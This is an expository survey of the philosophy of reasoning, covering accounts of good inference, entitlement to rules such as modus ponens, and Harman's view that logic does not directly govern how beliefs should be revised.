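Modus ponens is strict because if its premises are true, so is its conclusion, whatever else is true. Reasoning from testimony is defeasible, so it is good reasoning to infer "the shop is open" from "John told me that the shop is open", but not from "John told me that the shop is open, and John is a liar".

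Suppose you know that John is a liar but ignore this and believe him anyway. McHugh says your step still fits a good pattern of reasoning, and your mistake was to leave a defeater out of your starting points.

McHugh doubts that we could avoid all defeaters by writing exceptions into the pattern, because defeaters are so varied and can have defeaters of their own. For example, the rule "Believe what people tell you, unless they are liars" goes wrong when a liar is reading aloud from a train timetable, and a rule that allows for timetables goes wrong when the timetable is out of date.

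A step can also fit a good pattern by accident. The philosopher John Turri imagines someone who follows the rule "from any two beliefs, infer anything you like". Suppose this person believes that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The step fits modus ponens, but the person has not reasoned competently, since the same rule could just as easily have led to the conclusion that the moon is made of cheese. McHugh and Way therefore distinguish good patterns from competent reasoning, which requires at least following a good pattern.

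### Three accounts of a good step

The main accounts of good patterns can all be written in one form. Let P stand for the attitudes you start from and C for the one you end with. Moving from P to C is good reasoning if and only if, and because:

- rationality requires that if you have P, you have C (Broome's account, in its simplest version);
- the contents of the beliefs in P are reasons for C (the reasons account, which McHugh associates with Paul Grice and Jonathan Dancy);
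- other things equal, if P is fitting then C is fitting (McHugh and Way's account, on which a belief is fitting when it is true).

### Good steps as a way to become coherent

Broome's idea works well for the rain example. If someone believes that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but doesn't believe that the streets are wet, their beliefs seem incomplete, and modus ponens completes them. The idea also works when the starting beliefs are bad, since people can make even silly beliefs coherent.

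Optional conclusions are harder to explain. From "it is raining" you may correctly infer "it is raining or Lenin was an off-spin bowler for Nottinghamshire", but Worsnip, whose example this is, points out that nobody is irrational for lacking the second belief. So the step is good although no requirement corresponds to it. Broome suggests limiting such requirements to conclusions that the reasoner cares about. McHugh replies that modus ponens is equally good for people who had never cared about the conclusion. They already satisfied the limited requirement before they took the step, so bringing them to satisfy it can't be what makes the step good.

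Some bad steps, however, do bring a person into line with a requirement. In another of Worsnip's examples, you intend to attend your court hearing and believe that you must get your car fixed to do so, but you don't yet intend to get it fixed, so rationality requires you to change something. You also intend to call your aunt Hilda, and you believe that you must call her to get the car fixed. From these last two attitudes you conclude that you will get the car fixed. You are now coherent, but you reasoned like someone who thinks: "I'm going to the bar; to drink five bottles of tequila I must go to the bar; so I'll drink five bottles of tequila."

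In Broome's later view, correct reasoning follows a "basing permission", by which rationality permits you to hold C on the basis of P. This deals with optional conclusions, since you don't have to use a permission. McHugh and Way object that Broome derives these permissions from requirements of rationality, which don't determine which way to reason. Suppose that if you believe you ought to exercise, rationality requires you to intend to exercise. You could satisfy this requirement by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Rationality doesn't permit you to drop the belief because you lack the intention, but the requirement doesn't explain why.

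Worsnip raises a different problem, about how general the permissions are. If the permission for modus ponens means only that it is sometimes permissible to believe q on the basis of p and "if p then q", it is too weak to support a rule. It is also sometimes permissible to believe q on the basis of p alone, yet no rule lets us go from any belief to any other. If the permission means that this is always permissible, it is too strong. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining then it isn't raining, would be permitted to add the belief that it isn't raining, and so to contradict herself.

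Testimony is a problem too. Someone may be rational not to believe what she was told, for instance because she knows that the speaker lies. We could say that rationality requires her to believe it unless she has a defeating belief, but this explanation of a good step is circular if a defeating belief is one that makes the step bad.

We can't define a defeating belief as one that removes the requirement to take a step, because some beliefs remove the requirement without defeating the step. Suppose you intend to go to a match, and you believe that the bus would get you there and that the tram would do just as well. You aren't irrational if you don't decide to take the bus, so your belief about the tram removes any requirement to do so. But deciding to take the bus is still good reasoning, so that belief doesn't defeat the step.

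Together these cases are strong evidence against the idea that coherence makes a step of reasoning good. Good reasoning often makes a person more coherent, but a bad step can produce the same coherence.

### Premises as reasons

On the reasons account, "John told me that the shop is open" is a good premise for "the shop is open" because it is a reason to believe that the shop is open. The account allows for optional conclusions, since having a reason to believe something doesn't oblige you to believe it. It also explains defeaters, because reasons can lose their force when we learn more. And it correctly rejects "grass is green, so 79 is prime", which causes problems for other accounts, since the colour of grass is no reason to believe that 79 is prime.

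The account has trouble with reasoning that starts from a false belief. Suppose you mistakenly believe there is gin in your glass and reason from this to taking a sip. On the standard view, reasons are facts, so since there is no gin, you have no reason to take a sip. The account therefore wrongly counts the step as bad.

A defender can appeal to apparent reasons, which are considerations that it is rational to treat as reasons even if they are false. This works if you had good grounds for thinking that the glass contained gin, but not if the belief is irrational. Someone might know all the evidence that flying is safe and still irrationally believe that the plane will crash. "The plane will crash, so I won't board" is a good step, but the crash isn't even an apparent reason for this person, because it isn't rational for them to treat it as a reason.

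Another version says that *if* there is sufficient reason for the attitudes you start from, then the contents of your beliefs are reasons for the conclusion. The frightened passenger is no longer a counterexample, since there isn't sufficient reason to believe there will be a crash. But the gin case is a counterexample again, because even if you had excellent evidence that the glass contained gin, "there is gin in the glass" is still false and so not a reason.

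Strong evidence is sometimes misleading, so it is hard to insist that nobody ever has sufficient reason to believe a falsehood. We could instead go back to apparent reasons and say that if you have sufficient apparent reason for your starting points, their contents are apparent reasons for the conclusion. McHugh and Way think this may be circular, because which apparent reasons you have depends on which of your attitudes are rational, and that often depends on whether you reasoned well.

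A simpler repair, which McHugh considers, is to say that the premises must be reasons when they are true and when any intentions among the starting points are appropriate. The gin and plane crash examples then cause no trouble. McHugh still worries about premises that are true but give no reason at all. If a forced promise gives you no reason to keep it, "I promised" can be true without being a reason. But we could add "other things equal" to the account. McHugh and Way use that qualification themselves and don't object to it in a reasons account, although they ask how we should understand it. So bad starting points seem less damaging to the reasons account than they did at first.

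Rewards for having an attitude raise a separate problem. Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin. The money seems to count in favour of the intention, but "intending to drink it would make me rich, so I'll drink it" is bad reasoning. Defenders can say that such rewards are not reasons for the intention, or are reasons of the wrong kind. McHugh and Way reply that philosophers haven't agreed on how to make that distinction.

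In *Getting Things Right* (2022), McHugh and Way explain reasons in terms of good reasoning. They say that a reason for a response is, roughly, a premise of good reasoning from fitting responses to that response. Someone who accepts this can't also explain good reasoning in terms of reasons.

### Steps that preserve fittingness

An attitude is fitting when its object meets the standard for that kind of attitude. It is fitting to fear a tiger that is rushing at you, but not a kitten. A belief is fitting when it is true, and McHugh and Way assume, for illustration, that an intention is fitting when the intended action is permissible.

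Modus ponens preserves fittingness because it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The step about the gin also preserves fittingness, because if it is permissible to drink gin and there is gin in the glass, then it is permissible to take a sip. That conditional holds even if the glass actually contains petrol, since the test concerns only what follows if the starting points are fitting. The test also allows for optional conclusions, because nobody has to take every step that preserves fittingness.

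Testimony doesn't always preserve fittingness, because people lie, so the account includes "other things equal", which McHugh and Way explain in terms of what happens normally. They see testimony as a social practice whose function is to pass on information, and when it works as it should, what people say is true. A liar is an abnormal case, so adding the belief that the speaker lies defeats the step. The gambler's fallacy is bad reasoning because a coin that has just landed heads doesn't normally land tails next.

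Matches normally light when you strike them, even if most of the world's matches are wet, so "normally" here doesn't mean "usually". McHugh and Way therefore accept that "this is a fish egg, so it will develop into a fish" is good reasoning, although very few fish eggs develop into fish. They say that further facts defeat the step, and that a reasoner who doesn't know those facts isn't reasoning badly. They also think the point of reasoning is to get things right, which makes this hard to accept, since anyone who relied on that pattern would nearly always end up with a false belief.

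"Grass is green, so 79 is prime" is a harder case for the account. Because 79 is necessarily prime, this step can never lead from a truth to a falsehood. McHugh and Way first ask which pattern the reasoner is following. If it is "believe that the first number you think of is prime", the pattern doesn't preserve fittingness, and the reasoner is incompetent. But the pattern might be "from anything, infer some necessary truth", which does preserve fittingness. So does "from a necessary falsehood, infer anything", which would let someone go from "77 is prime" to "grass is blue".

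They therefore also require that a good pattern preserve fittingness because of a relationship between the starting points and the conclusion, not just because of one or the other. Their reason is that we need patterns that can guide us. "Infer some necessary truth" is no help, because if we could simply believe necessary truths, we wouldn't need to reason our way to them. Starting from a necessary falsehood gives us no tendency to arrive at the truth.

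This seems right, but it leaves open what the relationship is. An obvious candidate, mentioned in McHugh's later article, is the reasons account's original claim that the premises must *support* the conclusion, at least if they are well supported themselves.

Brunero (2019), in *Fittingness and Good Reasoning*, also argues that some steps preserve fittingness without being good. One such step, which McHugh reports, seems to go in the wrong direction. Suppose you intend to go to the match and believe that it would be wrong to steal your neighbour's car, and you conclude that you don't need to steal the car to get to the match. If going is permissible, so is anything you must do in order to go. So if your starting points are fitting, your conclusion is true. But the way to find out whether you need the car is to look up the buses. The starting points and the conclusion are related here, so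 the restriction doesn't exclude the step.

### The leap to Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it. Imagine someone who believes the Peano axioms, a short list of basic assumptions about whole numbers, and infers the theorem from them in a single step, with no proof. Philosophers who discuss this case assume that the axioms entail the theorem. If so, the step can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The axioms are also highly relevant to the theorem, yet the reasoning seems terrible.

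McHugh and Way reply that the pattern is good, and that we think otherwise because we can hardly imagine anyone following it competently without the steps in between. They say the same about someone who knows no chemistry and infers "it's H₂O" from "it's water". Competent reasoning requires some sensitivity to the fact that the pattern is good, which both people lack.

Worsnip's own account leads to a similar verdict. He compares correct reasoning to correct belief. A belief is correct if it is true, even if the believer has no evidence for it. In the same way, he says, all valid reasoning is correct, because it leads from correct beliefs to correct beliefs. But whether you are *justified* in taking the step depends partly on whether you implicitly grasp that the rule is correct. Someone who leaps to Fermat's theorem doesn't grasp this. Worsnip's condition resembles Boghossian's Taking Condition,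 but it applies to justified inference, not to inference as such. Because the grasp is not an extra premise, Worsnip thinks he avoids Carroll's regress.

This has the advantage that Worsnip doesn't have to say which valid steps are simple enough to be good. Anyone who calls the leap a bad step and modus ponens a good one does have to say this, and a step that is obvious to a mathematician may be opaque to everyone else. But if a valid step is one that can't lead from truth to falsehood, then "grass is green, so 79 is prime" is valid and, on Worsnip's view, correct. He can reply that the reasoner isn't justified in taking the step, but that doesn't seem to be the whole problem. A brilliant mathematician might see at once how the axioms lead to Fermat's theorem, but no one, however talented, could see how the colour of grass leads to 79 being prime.

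### Coordinated epistemic reasons

In *Inference and Rationality*, Sturgeon uses the term "coordinated epistemic reason" for a reason that both produces a belief and is evidence for it. This idea applies to what happens in a particular person's mind, whereas the three accounts above are about patterns.

Suppose someone's belief that grass is green causes her to believe that 79 is prime. The belief about grass has the causal role but not the evidential one, since it is no evidence that 79 is prime, so she has no coordinated reason for her conclusion. The conclusion couldn't have been false, but that doesn't help, because the test is whether she has evidence for it.

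The leap to Fermat's theorem is a harder case, because the axioms do bear on the theorem and believing them does cause the person to believe it. If a coordinated reason were just one belief that plays both roles, the leap would pass the test. To exclude it, fusion has to mean that the belief causes the conclusion *because of* the way it supports that conclusion. Someone who works through a proof meets this condition, because at each line she responds to what makes the next line follow. If the person who leaps would have been just as ready to infer a false statement that looked like Fermat's, then the support the axioms give the theorem played no part in her inference.

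This locates the fault plausibly, and it doesn't require her to have an opinion about whether her premises support her conclusion. But it depends heavily on the phrase "because of the way it supports it", which raises the old problem of when a cause works in the right way. To handle the gin case, we must also count a false premise as evidentially relevant if it would support the conclusion were it true. The idea doesn't compete with an account of good patterns, since it needs one to explain when one thing supports another.

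### Whether reasoning has an aim

Perhaps the standards for steps and for starting points both come from the aim of reasoning. McHugh and Way (2017) say that reasoning is a functional kind, like a clock or a knife, and that its point is to get fitting attitudes. This would explain why true beliefs and permissible intentions are good starting points, and why good steps are those that preserve fittingness.

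Other proposals about the aim of reasoning explain less. McHugh points out that almost any starting point would do if the aim were coherence, as in Broome's theory, or finding justifications for what we already think, as Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest. If the aim were to respond to reasons, and only facts we know could be our reasons, we should reason only from what we know.

Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment’s aimless heart*, argues that when we infer, we don't aim at the truth at all. His example is Winifred, who is asked to buy gin for a party. She thinks "It's Sunday today" and "Stores here don't sell liquor on Sundays", and concludes that she can't buy gin today. The argument has two premises:

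1. If you rationally do one thing in order to achieve another, you do it because you represent it as a means to the other.
2. When you infer a conclusion, you don't do so because you represent believing that conclusion as a means to believing the truth.

It follows that when Winifred draws her conclusion, she isn't rationally aiming to believe the truth.

Vermaire supports the first premise with the example of an auction. You raise your hand because you think this is a way to bid. You also know that raising your hand burns calories, and you would like to burn more, but that isn't why you raise it, so burning calories isn't your aim. The representation needn't be a conscious belief; a hunch or an impression is enough.

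The second premise depends on the order of events. Before Winifred concludes that she can't buy gin, she has no view about whether she can, so she has no view about whether the belief that she can't would be true. Once she has a view about that, she has in effect reached her conclusion. It doesn't help to suppose that she first formed a background belief that believing this is a way to get the truth. If she was aiming at the truth when she formed that background belief, she needed another one before it, and so on without end. Somewhere she must form a view without aiming at the truth. Aiming at money or happiness wouldn't raise this problem, since you could learn that a belief would make you rich before you held it.

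McHugh and Way answer the first premise by saying that you can aim at the truth just by being disposed to follow reliable rules and to stop using those that lead you astray. Vermaire replies that being disposed to react to something isn't the same as aiming at it. People are disposed to become drowsy when they inhale chloroform, without aiming at drowsiness. And someone who stops using a rule because she *sees* that it leads her astray does represent means and ends.

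But she represents the rule, not the particular conclusion, and this suggests a different objection. Perhaps a general belief that reasoning in certain ways leads to the truth guides Winifred's inferences, as a general intention guides the strokes of Boghossian's tennis player. Vermaire considers a similar proposal, but says she would still have to get from the general belief to the belief that *this* conclusion is a way to the truth. If she did need that second belief, it would come too early, as he says. But it isn't clear that she needs it, any more than the tennis player needs a separate thought about each stroke. So the first premise is convincing for deliberate acts such as bidding, but doubtful for skilled acts guided by a general policy.

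Vermaire denies only that the last step, from considering a question to believing the answer, aims at the truth. People can still aim at it earlier, as Winifred does when she asks herself whether she can get the gin, tries to remember the opening hours and checks that it really is Sunday. If he is right, we can't explain why evidence makes beliefs rational by saying that it helps us get what we are after when we infer. McHugh and Way would have to give up their explanation of why good steps are worth taking, but not necessarily their account of which steps are good, since a belief can be correct when it is true, and a pattern can lead from true beliefs to true beliefs, whether or not anyone is aiming at the truth. Vermaire suggests that a reasoner is answering a question about how things are, rather than choosing which beliefs to have, and that evidence bears directly on that question.

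## What entitles a reasoner to the basic rules of logic

A detective who infers the butler's guilt from fingerprints can defend the step by citing what she knows about fingerprints. Someone who believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained the streets are wet, has much less to cite when she concludes that the streets are wet. She can say that the premises guarantee the conclusion, but if asked how she knows that, she will probably use modus ponens in her answer, which is the rule she is trying to defend.

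Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, sets out the problem for a thinker whose only basic rule is modus ponens. She is disposed to reason by the rule, and she may also believe that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. A child can have the disposition without the belief. To justify the belief, the thinker could claim simply to see that the rule is valid, but in 2001 Boghossian thought that "intuition" was only "a name for the mystery". Or she could argue for it from the truth-table for "if", on which "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false:

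1. Suppose that p is true and that "if p then q" is true.
2. By the truth-table, if p is true and "if p then q" is true, then q is true.
3. So q is true.

The step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is modus ponens. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular because the arguer has to use the rule she is defending, even though the conclusion isn't among the premises.

Appealing to experience doesn't avoid the circle. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that we should accept whichever logic belongs to the theory that best fits our observations. But we already have to use logic to identify that theory, reasoning that the best theory is the one with a certain feature, that this theory has the feature, and that it is therefore the best. Concluding that nobody is entitled to modus ponens is no easier, since anyone who reached that conclusion by deduction would not be entitled to it.

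Rule-circular arguments are better than arguments that assume their conclusion, which can prove anything. Many rules can't be used to support themselves. But some terrible rules can, such as "from any proposition, infer that all snow is white":

1. Suppose that P, where P is any proposition you like.
2. So all snow is white (by the rule).
3. So if P, then all snow is white.

Since P could be anything, it seems to follow that the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If the truth-table argument is any better than this one, that must be because we are already entitled to use modus ponens but not the snow rule.

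### Rules that preserve truth

Reliabilists think that a method of forming beliefs justifies them if it reliably leads to truths. For deduction, the simplest version is that we are entitled to use a rule if it is valid. Boghossian rejects this view because it would also justify someone who leaps to an instance of Fermat's theorem without knowing anything about the proof. In *Blind Reasoning*, he and Williamson debate what should replace it.

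Reliabilists often reply that their account covers only simple inferences. Boghossian answers that a simple inference is presumably one whose validity is easy to see, in which case seeing its validity justifies it, not its reliability. Reliabilists could also say that we should ask how the person acquired her rule, since people who pick up rules by guessing mostly pick up bad ones. This seems a good answer to the Fermat case, but it doesn't help with Laurence BonJour's fictional character Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people think he isn't justified. But we can imagine that he was born with his power, as people may be born with a readiness to use modus ponens, so reliabilists need to explain why the two cases differ or accept that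 Norman is justified.

Norman seems irresponsible because he can't tell that he has any grounds for his belief. This suggests the opposite view, that a reasoner must be able to know by reflection that her premises are a good reason for her conclusion. But suppose she has somehow learned that every inference by modus ponens is valid. She would need modus ponens to apply this to her inference about the rain, as in Wright's regress about following rules, so she must already be entitled to use it.

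Perhaps a reasoner sees directly that this particular inference is valid. Boghossian thinks that she would still have to infer that she is justified in believing the conclusion. Wright suggested that she might not have to, because recognising the validity could justify the conclusion directly, as seeing the sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian thinks the case is more like seeing dark clouds and believing that it will rain, which involves an inference even if nobody notices it.

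### Entitlement from having the concept

Boghossian concludes that some reasoning must be "blind but blameless", meaning that we can be entitled to it without being able to say anything in its favour. His explanation rests on what it takes to have a concept. Suppose that nobody can have the concept *if* without being disposed to infer by modus ponens. Then nobody could have checked the rule before adopting it, because without that disposition they couldn't think about "if" at all. So we can't blame anyone for using the rule unchecked.

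This gives Boghossian a way to tell the two circular arguments apart. He holds that a rule-circular argument can justify belief in a rule only if the rule helps to fix what one of the reasoner's words means. Modus ponens helps to fix the meaning of "if", but people can use "all" without inferring that snow is white from everything they hear. The truth-table argument then takes the reasoner from one use of modus ponens, to which she is entitled, to the belief that the rule always works. It won't persuade a sceptic who rejects modus ponens, but Boghossian accepts that a justification can be genuine without persuading a doubter. *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity* (Demont 2008) quotes Wright's objection that this may explain how we could know that the rule is valid, but not our right to claim that we know it.

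The more pressing worry is that people can attach bad rules to a word. The logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has two rules. From any A you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" you may infer B. So from "it rained" you may infer "it rained tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that, "the moon is made of cheese". One can even use the tonk rules to build a rule-circular defence of them. In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian replies that there is no such concept as tonk, because someone prepared to infer anything from anything would no longer count as having beliefs or making inferences.

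The philosopher Michael Dummett discusses "boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. He suggests that people who use it infer "he is boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is boche". This example is harder to dismiss, because bigots who say such things do seem to be expressing thoughts. But learning the word does not entitle anyone to believe that Germans are cruel.

Requiring that the rules for a concept never lead from truths to falsehoods would rule out "boche", but it isn't enough, because you could still become entitled to believe a deep theorem just by making up a word. Boghossian's example is "flurg". Its rules let you infer that any elliptic curve is flurg, and that anything flurg corresponds to a modular form. Together they let you infer that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form. This is true, but Andrew Wiles had to prove much of it to get to Fermat's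 theorem.

Boghossian's solution is to distinguish defective concepts from good ones. To have the concept *neutrino*, you only have to accept that if anything fits the physicists' theory, neutrinos do. You can do that without believing the theory, so you can still ask whether there are any neutrinos. But you can have the concepts "Boche" and "flurg" only if you accept a claim about the world, so they don't leave such questions open. He holds that we should use a cautious, conditional version of a concept when one is available. Someone who reasons with "if" has no conditional version to use instead, because she would need "if" to state the condition. So she can't be blamed for using modus ponens.

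This is ingenious, but Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, points out three gaps:

- It may ask too much of simple reasoners. According to an ancient story, Chrysippus' dog chose between roads by eliminating the others, and it is doubtful that the dog had the concept of the rule it was following.
- Once we know that some concepts are defective, we need an explanation of why responsible reasoners don't have to check theirs.
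- The argument shows at most that the reasoner isn't irresponsible. It doesn't show that she has inherited a good reason to believe her conclusion from her premises.

The third gap seems the most serious. A person with no alternative to a rule has an excellent excuse for using it, but people can also have excellent excuses for holding badly supported beliefs. Requiring the rule to be valid as well doesn't obviously help, since someone could be blameless in using the rule and merely lucky that it is valid.

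Williamson replies in *Blind Reasoning* by disputing the premise about concepts. He argues that people can reject a rule and still have the concept, because they understand the word for it. The logician Vann McGee, for instance, has argued that modus ponens fails for some conditionals that contain other conditionals, yet he clearly understands "if".

Boghossian replies that such experts still feel inclined to make the inference but resist it for theoretical reasons. Williamson then imagines an expert who rejects the step from "A and B" to "A", and who eventually loses even the inclination to make it and forgets why she gave it up. Boghossian (2020) answers in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* that she no longer has our concept of "and". He compares her to a child who refuses, for no reason, to go from "she ate the apple and the pear" to "she ate the apple", and so hasn't learned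 the word. This seems right about the child, but the expert once used the word correctly, and it is less clear when she stopped understanding it.

Wright thinks that Boghossian didn't need such a tight connection. Understanding a word is knowing how to use it properly, which doesn't even require a disposition to use it that way. Speakers are normally expected to follow the practice unless they have a reason not to, and this expectation is enough to make following it responsible.

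### Why Boghossian changed his mind

By 2020 Boghossian had decided that trying to do without intuitions was futile. He still thinks the concept-based account works for some basic logic, but he came to doubt that understanding could explain all the knowledge that doesn't rely on experience.

Understanding a concept can justify a belief that isn't part of that understanding. You can have the concept of a quadrilateral, a closed figure with four straight sides, without having thought about its angles, and then work out that it has four interior angles. But in cases of the kind made famous by Edmund Gettier, where a person has a true belief and good grounds for it but is right only by luck, most people judge that the person lacks knowledge without being able to derive this from any definition. Boghossian now thinks that it simply seems true to them, and that this intellectual seeming justifies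 the judgement.

His other reason concerns claims about what is right or wrong. If someone's concept of wrongness implied that ignoring others' pain is wrong, we could still ask whether it was the correct concept. It makes no sense to ask this about a concept of quadrilaterals that gives them four sides. Boghossian thinks the same argument applies to concepts of rationality and justified belief. If so, understanding alone can't show which ways of reasoning are justified, even if it explains why we use some of them.

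But appealing to intuition doesn't avoid his earlier argument about insight. Even if modus ponens seems valid to someone, she must still apply this to the rain, and she can't do so by inference without assuming the entitlement we want to explain. Boghossian's example of the tennis player shows how the seeming could guide her without inference, but not why it would entitle her to reason as she does.

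### Rules we can't do without

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter trace our entitlement to basic methods to what we need those methods for. They think rationality requires us to pursue certain projects, such as making sense of the world and deciding what to do. On their view, roughly, we are entitled to a basic method if it could let us succeed in such a project and we couldn't succeed if the method didn't work.

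Suppose someone knows that if she misses the eight o'clock train she will miss her interview, and she has just missed the train. If she can't put these facts together, she can't plan at all. So modus ponens seems to pass the test. Norman's clairvoyance doesn't, because people understand the world and make decisions without it, and neither does the snow rule, which nobody needs for anything.

One objection is that this shows only that modus ponens is useful, as it would be useful to intend to drink a toxin if a billionaire offered a million dollars for the intention. The cases differ, because the billionaire pays whether or not the intention is sensible, while an unreliable rule won't help anyone understand the world. But it is possible that no method works, and then our need for one wouldn't be evidence that its conclusions are true. Also, a rule that agreed with modus ponens except for sentences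 too long for anyone to read would serve our projects equally well, so the need to plan doesn't explain why we should use one rule and not the other.

Sinan Dogramaci starts from a different need, our need to learn from each other. If you and I reason by the same basic rules, I can accept your conclusions without repeating your reasoning, because I would have reached them from the same evidence. If you used other rules, I would have to check each step. Dogramaci suggests that we call people irrational for breaking the shared rules because doing so keeps us reasoning alike, which lets us trust each other's testimony.

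Dogramaci's account explains well why we care how strangers reason. But a community could agree on the gambler's fallacy, and its members would then readily pass mistakes to each other, so the shared rules have to be reliable too. And someone alone on an island would still be right to infer from the rain that the ground is wet, even if no one ever hears about it. So the account seems to explain why we praise good reasoning better than it explains what makes reasoning good.

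### The same evidence, different skills

So far the question has been what entitles someone to a rule she can already use. Another question is whether being able to use the rule affects what she is justified in inferring. Evidentialists think only her evidence determines this. They mean propositional justification, which she can have for a conclusion without inferring it.

Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, describes two birdwatchers who hear the same song. Neil, a novice, infers that it comes from a predatory bird. Ed, an expert, infers only that it comes from a predatory bird or a mimic. Both inferences are reasonable. Evidentialists can explain the difference by saying that Ed has more evidence, since he knows that mimics also make this sound. On this view, competence is just more evidence, which links what a person observes to the conclusions it supports.

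Kearl accepts this for skills that people acquire by learning, but not for basic ones such as generalising from a sample. Suppose 99 balls drawn from an urn of 100 are all black. Larry believes this makes it probable that the last ball is black, and concludes that it is. Moe reaches the same conclusion, although colleagues he trusts have wrongly persuaded him that the first 99 balls don't make it probable. If Moe's competence consisted in having evidence that the sample supports the conclusion, he would have lost that competence. Kearl thinks Moe is still competent and that there is something good about his inference, just as there was something good about Huckleberry Finn helping Jim escape from slavery while believing it was wrong.

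Moe isn't a very persuasive example, since ignoring well-informed friends looks like a fault even when they are mistaken. Curly is a better one. He accepts the link between the 99 balls and the last one, but his colleagues have convinced him that the 99 balls and the link together don't make it probable that the last ball is black. If this doubt undermines his competence, then being competent seems to require evidence for a further link, then for another, without end. So at some point competence can't require more evidence, and the person must simply be able to reason from what she has.

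Evidentialists have several replies:

- **Evidence needn't consist of propositions.** Some evidentialists count a person's whole mental state as evidence, including her dispositions to infer. This stops the regress, because a disposition isn't a premise. Kearl objects that it is then evidence in name only. Being able to generalise doesn't make it any more probable that the last ball is black, and nobody bases a belief about the ball on it.
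- **Experts perceive more.** A radiologist may see a compound fracture where the patient sees only a broken bone, so they start from different evidence. This is plausible for the X-ray, but Kearl thinks that there are also cases in which the evidence really is the same.
- **Competence matters only for doxastic justification.** On this reply, someone who can't generalise still has good grounds for believing that the last ball is black, but can't make use of them. Kearl answers that this abandons the evidentialists' own explanation of the birdwatchers.

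Kearl's answer to the last reply seems too quick. Evidentialists can say that Ed's training gave him extra evidence, and that basic abilities affect only whether a person can use the evidence she has. But that view implies that anyone who accepts a few axioms has good grounds for every theorem that follows from them, including theorems no human could prove. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much we should expect of reasoners with limited abilities.

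Kearl's view, inferential dogmatism, is that a person who knows how to make a basic kind of inference is justified in making it unless she has evidence against it. She doesn't first need evidence that such inferences are good. This view fits the way people reason, but it depends on what counts as knowing how to make an inference. Norman's power gives him true beliefs and he knows of nothing that counts against it, so Kearl would have to explain why Norman has only a reliable habit while Larry has a skill.

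## Choosing between accepting the conclusion and giving up a premise

The person who remembers rain in the night, and who believes that if it rained the streets are wet, looks out of the window and sees dry streets. Her argument is still valid, but she shouldn't conclude that the streets are wet. She could instead conclude from the dry streets that it didn't rain, which is modus tollens (if p then q; not q; so not p). Or she could go on believing that it rained and give up the conditional, since a warm wind may have dried the streets before she woke. As Worsnip points out, modus ponens has no priority over modus tollens here. So even if modus ponens is good reasoning, people who believe its premises don't always have to draw its conclusion.

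### Harman's case against logic as a guide

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman concluded from cases like this that the principles of reasoning are principles for revising beliefs and intentions, and that logic doesn't supply them. He had already set out much of the argument in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). As a principle of logic, modus ponens concerns what must be true if certain other things are true, not what to believe, and it has no exceptions. Any rule about belief that we model on it will have exceptions, such as the case of the dry streets.

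Another exception can arise without any conflict. "It rained" entails "it rained or pigs can fly". The second is true if the first is, and no evidence counts against it, but there is no point in believing it, and someone who tried to store every triviality of this kind would have no room for anything else. Harman calls this cluttering the mind. He means only explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores. People also implicitly believe indefinitely many things without having to store them, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because these follow obviously from what they explicitly believe.

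Perhaps logic at least settles what we shouldn't believe, through the rule "avoid inconsistency". Harman thinks this rule has exceptions too, since people can discover that their beliefs conflict without having the time or ability to work out the best repair. An old puzzle about heaps is a good example. A million grains of sand make a heap, taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and a single grain isn't a heap. These can't all be true, because by removing grains one at a time we would get down to a heap of one grain. Most people who see the problem can't tell which belief to give up. Harman's advice is to live with the contradiction and keep it fairly isolated. The isolation matters because in classical logic anything whatever follows from a contradiction. (He also argues that a sensible person believes that some of her own beliefs are false, but that example turns on how small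 risks add up.)

Harman also asked why logic should be special even here. We shouldn't go on believing things we know can't all be true, but the reason they can't may come from physics or geology rather than logic. One could reply that anyone who knows they conflict must also have beliefs about physics that logically contradict the others. Harman wasn't sure. He felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, but he couldn't say what it was.

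His own view was that reasoners should look for the best overall account while changing their beliefs as little as possible. If the woman at the window remembers the rain vividly and the morning is hot and windy, she should give up the conditional, since that changes little else in what she believes and lets her explain both the memory and the dry streets. If she only half remembers a drumming noise, it makes more sense to give up the belief that it rained. The logic is the same in both cases, and from it she can tell only that she has to give up some belief.

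McHugh replies that arguments of this kind fail to distinguish the step from the state it leaves the reasoner in. Someone who believes that the forecast is accurate, and that it predicted sun, can infer without fault that it is sunny. If the sky is plainly overcast, she will end up with a bad belief, but only because she should have reconsidered her premises. Logic could therefore still determine which steps are good. This seems right, and it defends modus ponens against the charge of being bad reasoning. But knowing that the step would be good doesn't help her decide whether to take it.

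### Bridge principles

What she needs is a principle that connects entailment with what she ought to believe. The philosopher John MacFarlane called these bridge principles in an unpublished paper of 2004, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes the choices he identified for anyone who wants to write one:

- **Strength.** When premises entail a conclusion, is it that you *ought* to believe the conclusion, that you *may*, or only that you *have a reason* to?
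- **Polarity.** Does the principle concern believing the conclusion, or only not disbelieving it?
- **Scope.** How much does the "ought" (or "may", or "reason") govern?

Principles linking belief in premises to belief in a conclusion differ in where they place "ought". Compare "if you drink, you ought not to drive" with "you ought not to drink and drive". After a drink, you can comply with the first only by not driving, while the second forbids doing both, without favouring either. A narrow-scope principle has the form "if you believe the premises, then you ought to believe the conclusion". A wide-scope principle has the form "you ought to see to it that, if you believe the premises, you believe the conclusion", and you can satisfy it by dropping a premise. A third kind of principle has "ought" on both sides: if you ought to believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion.

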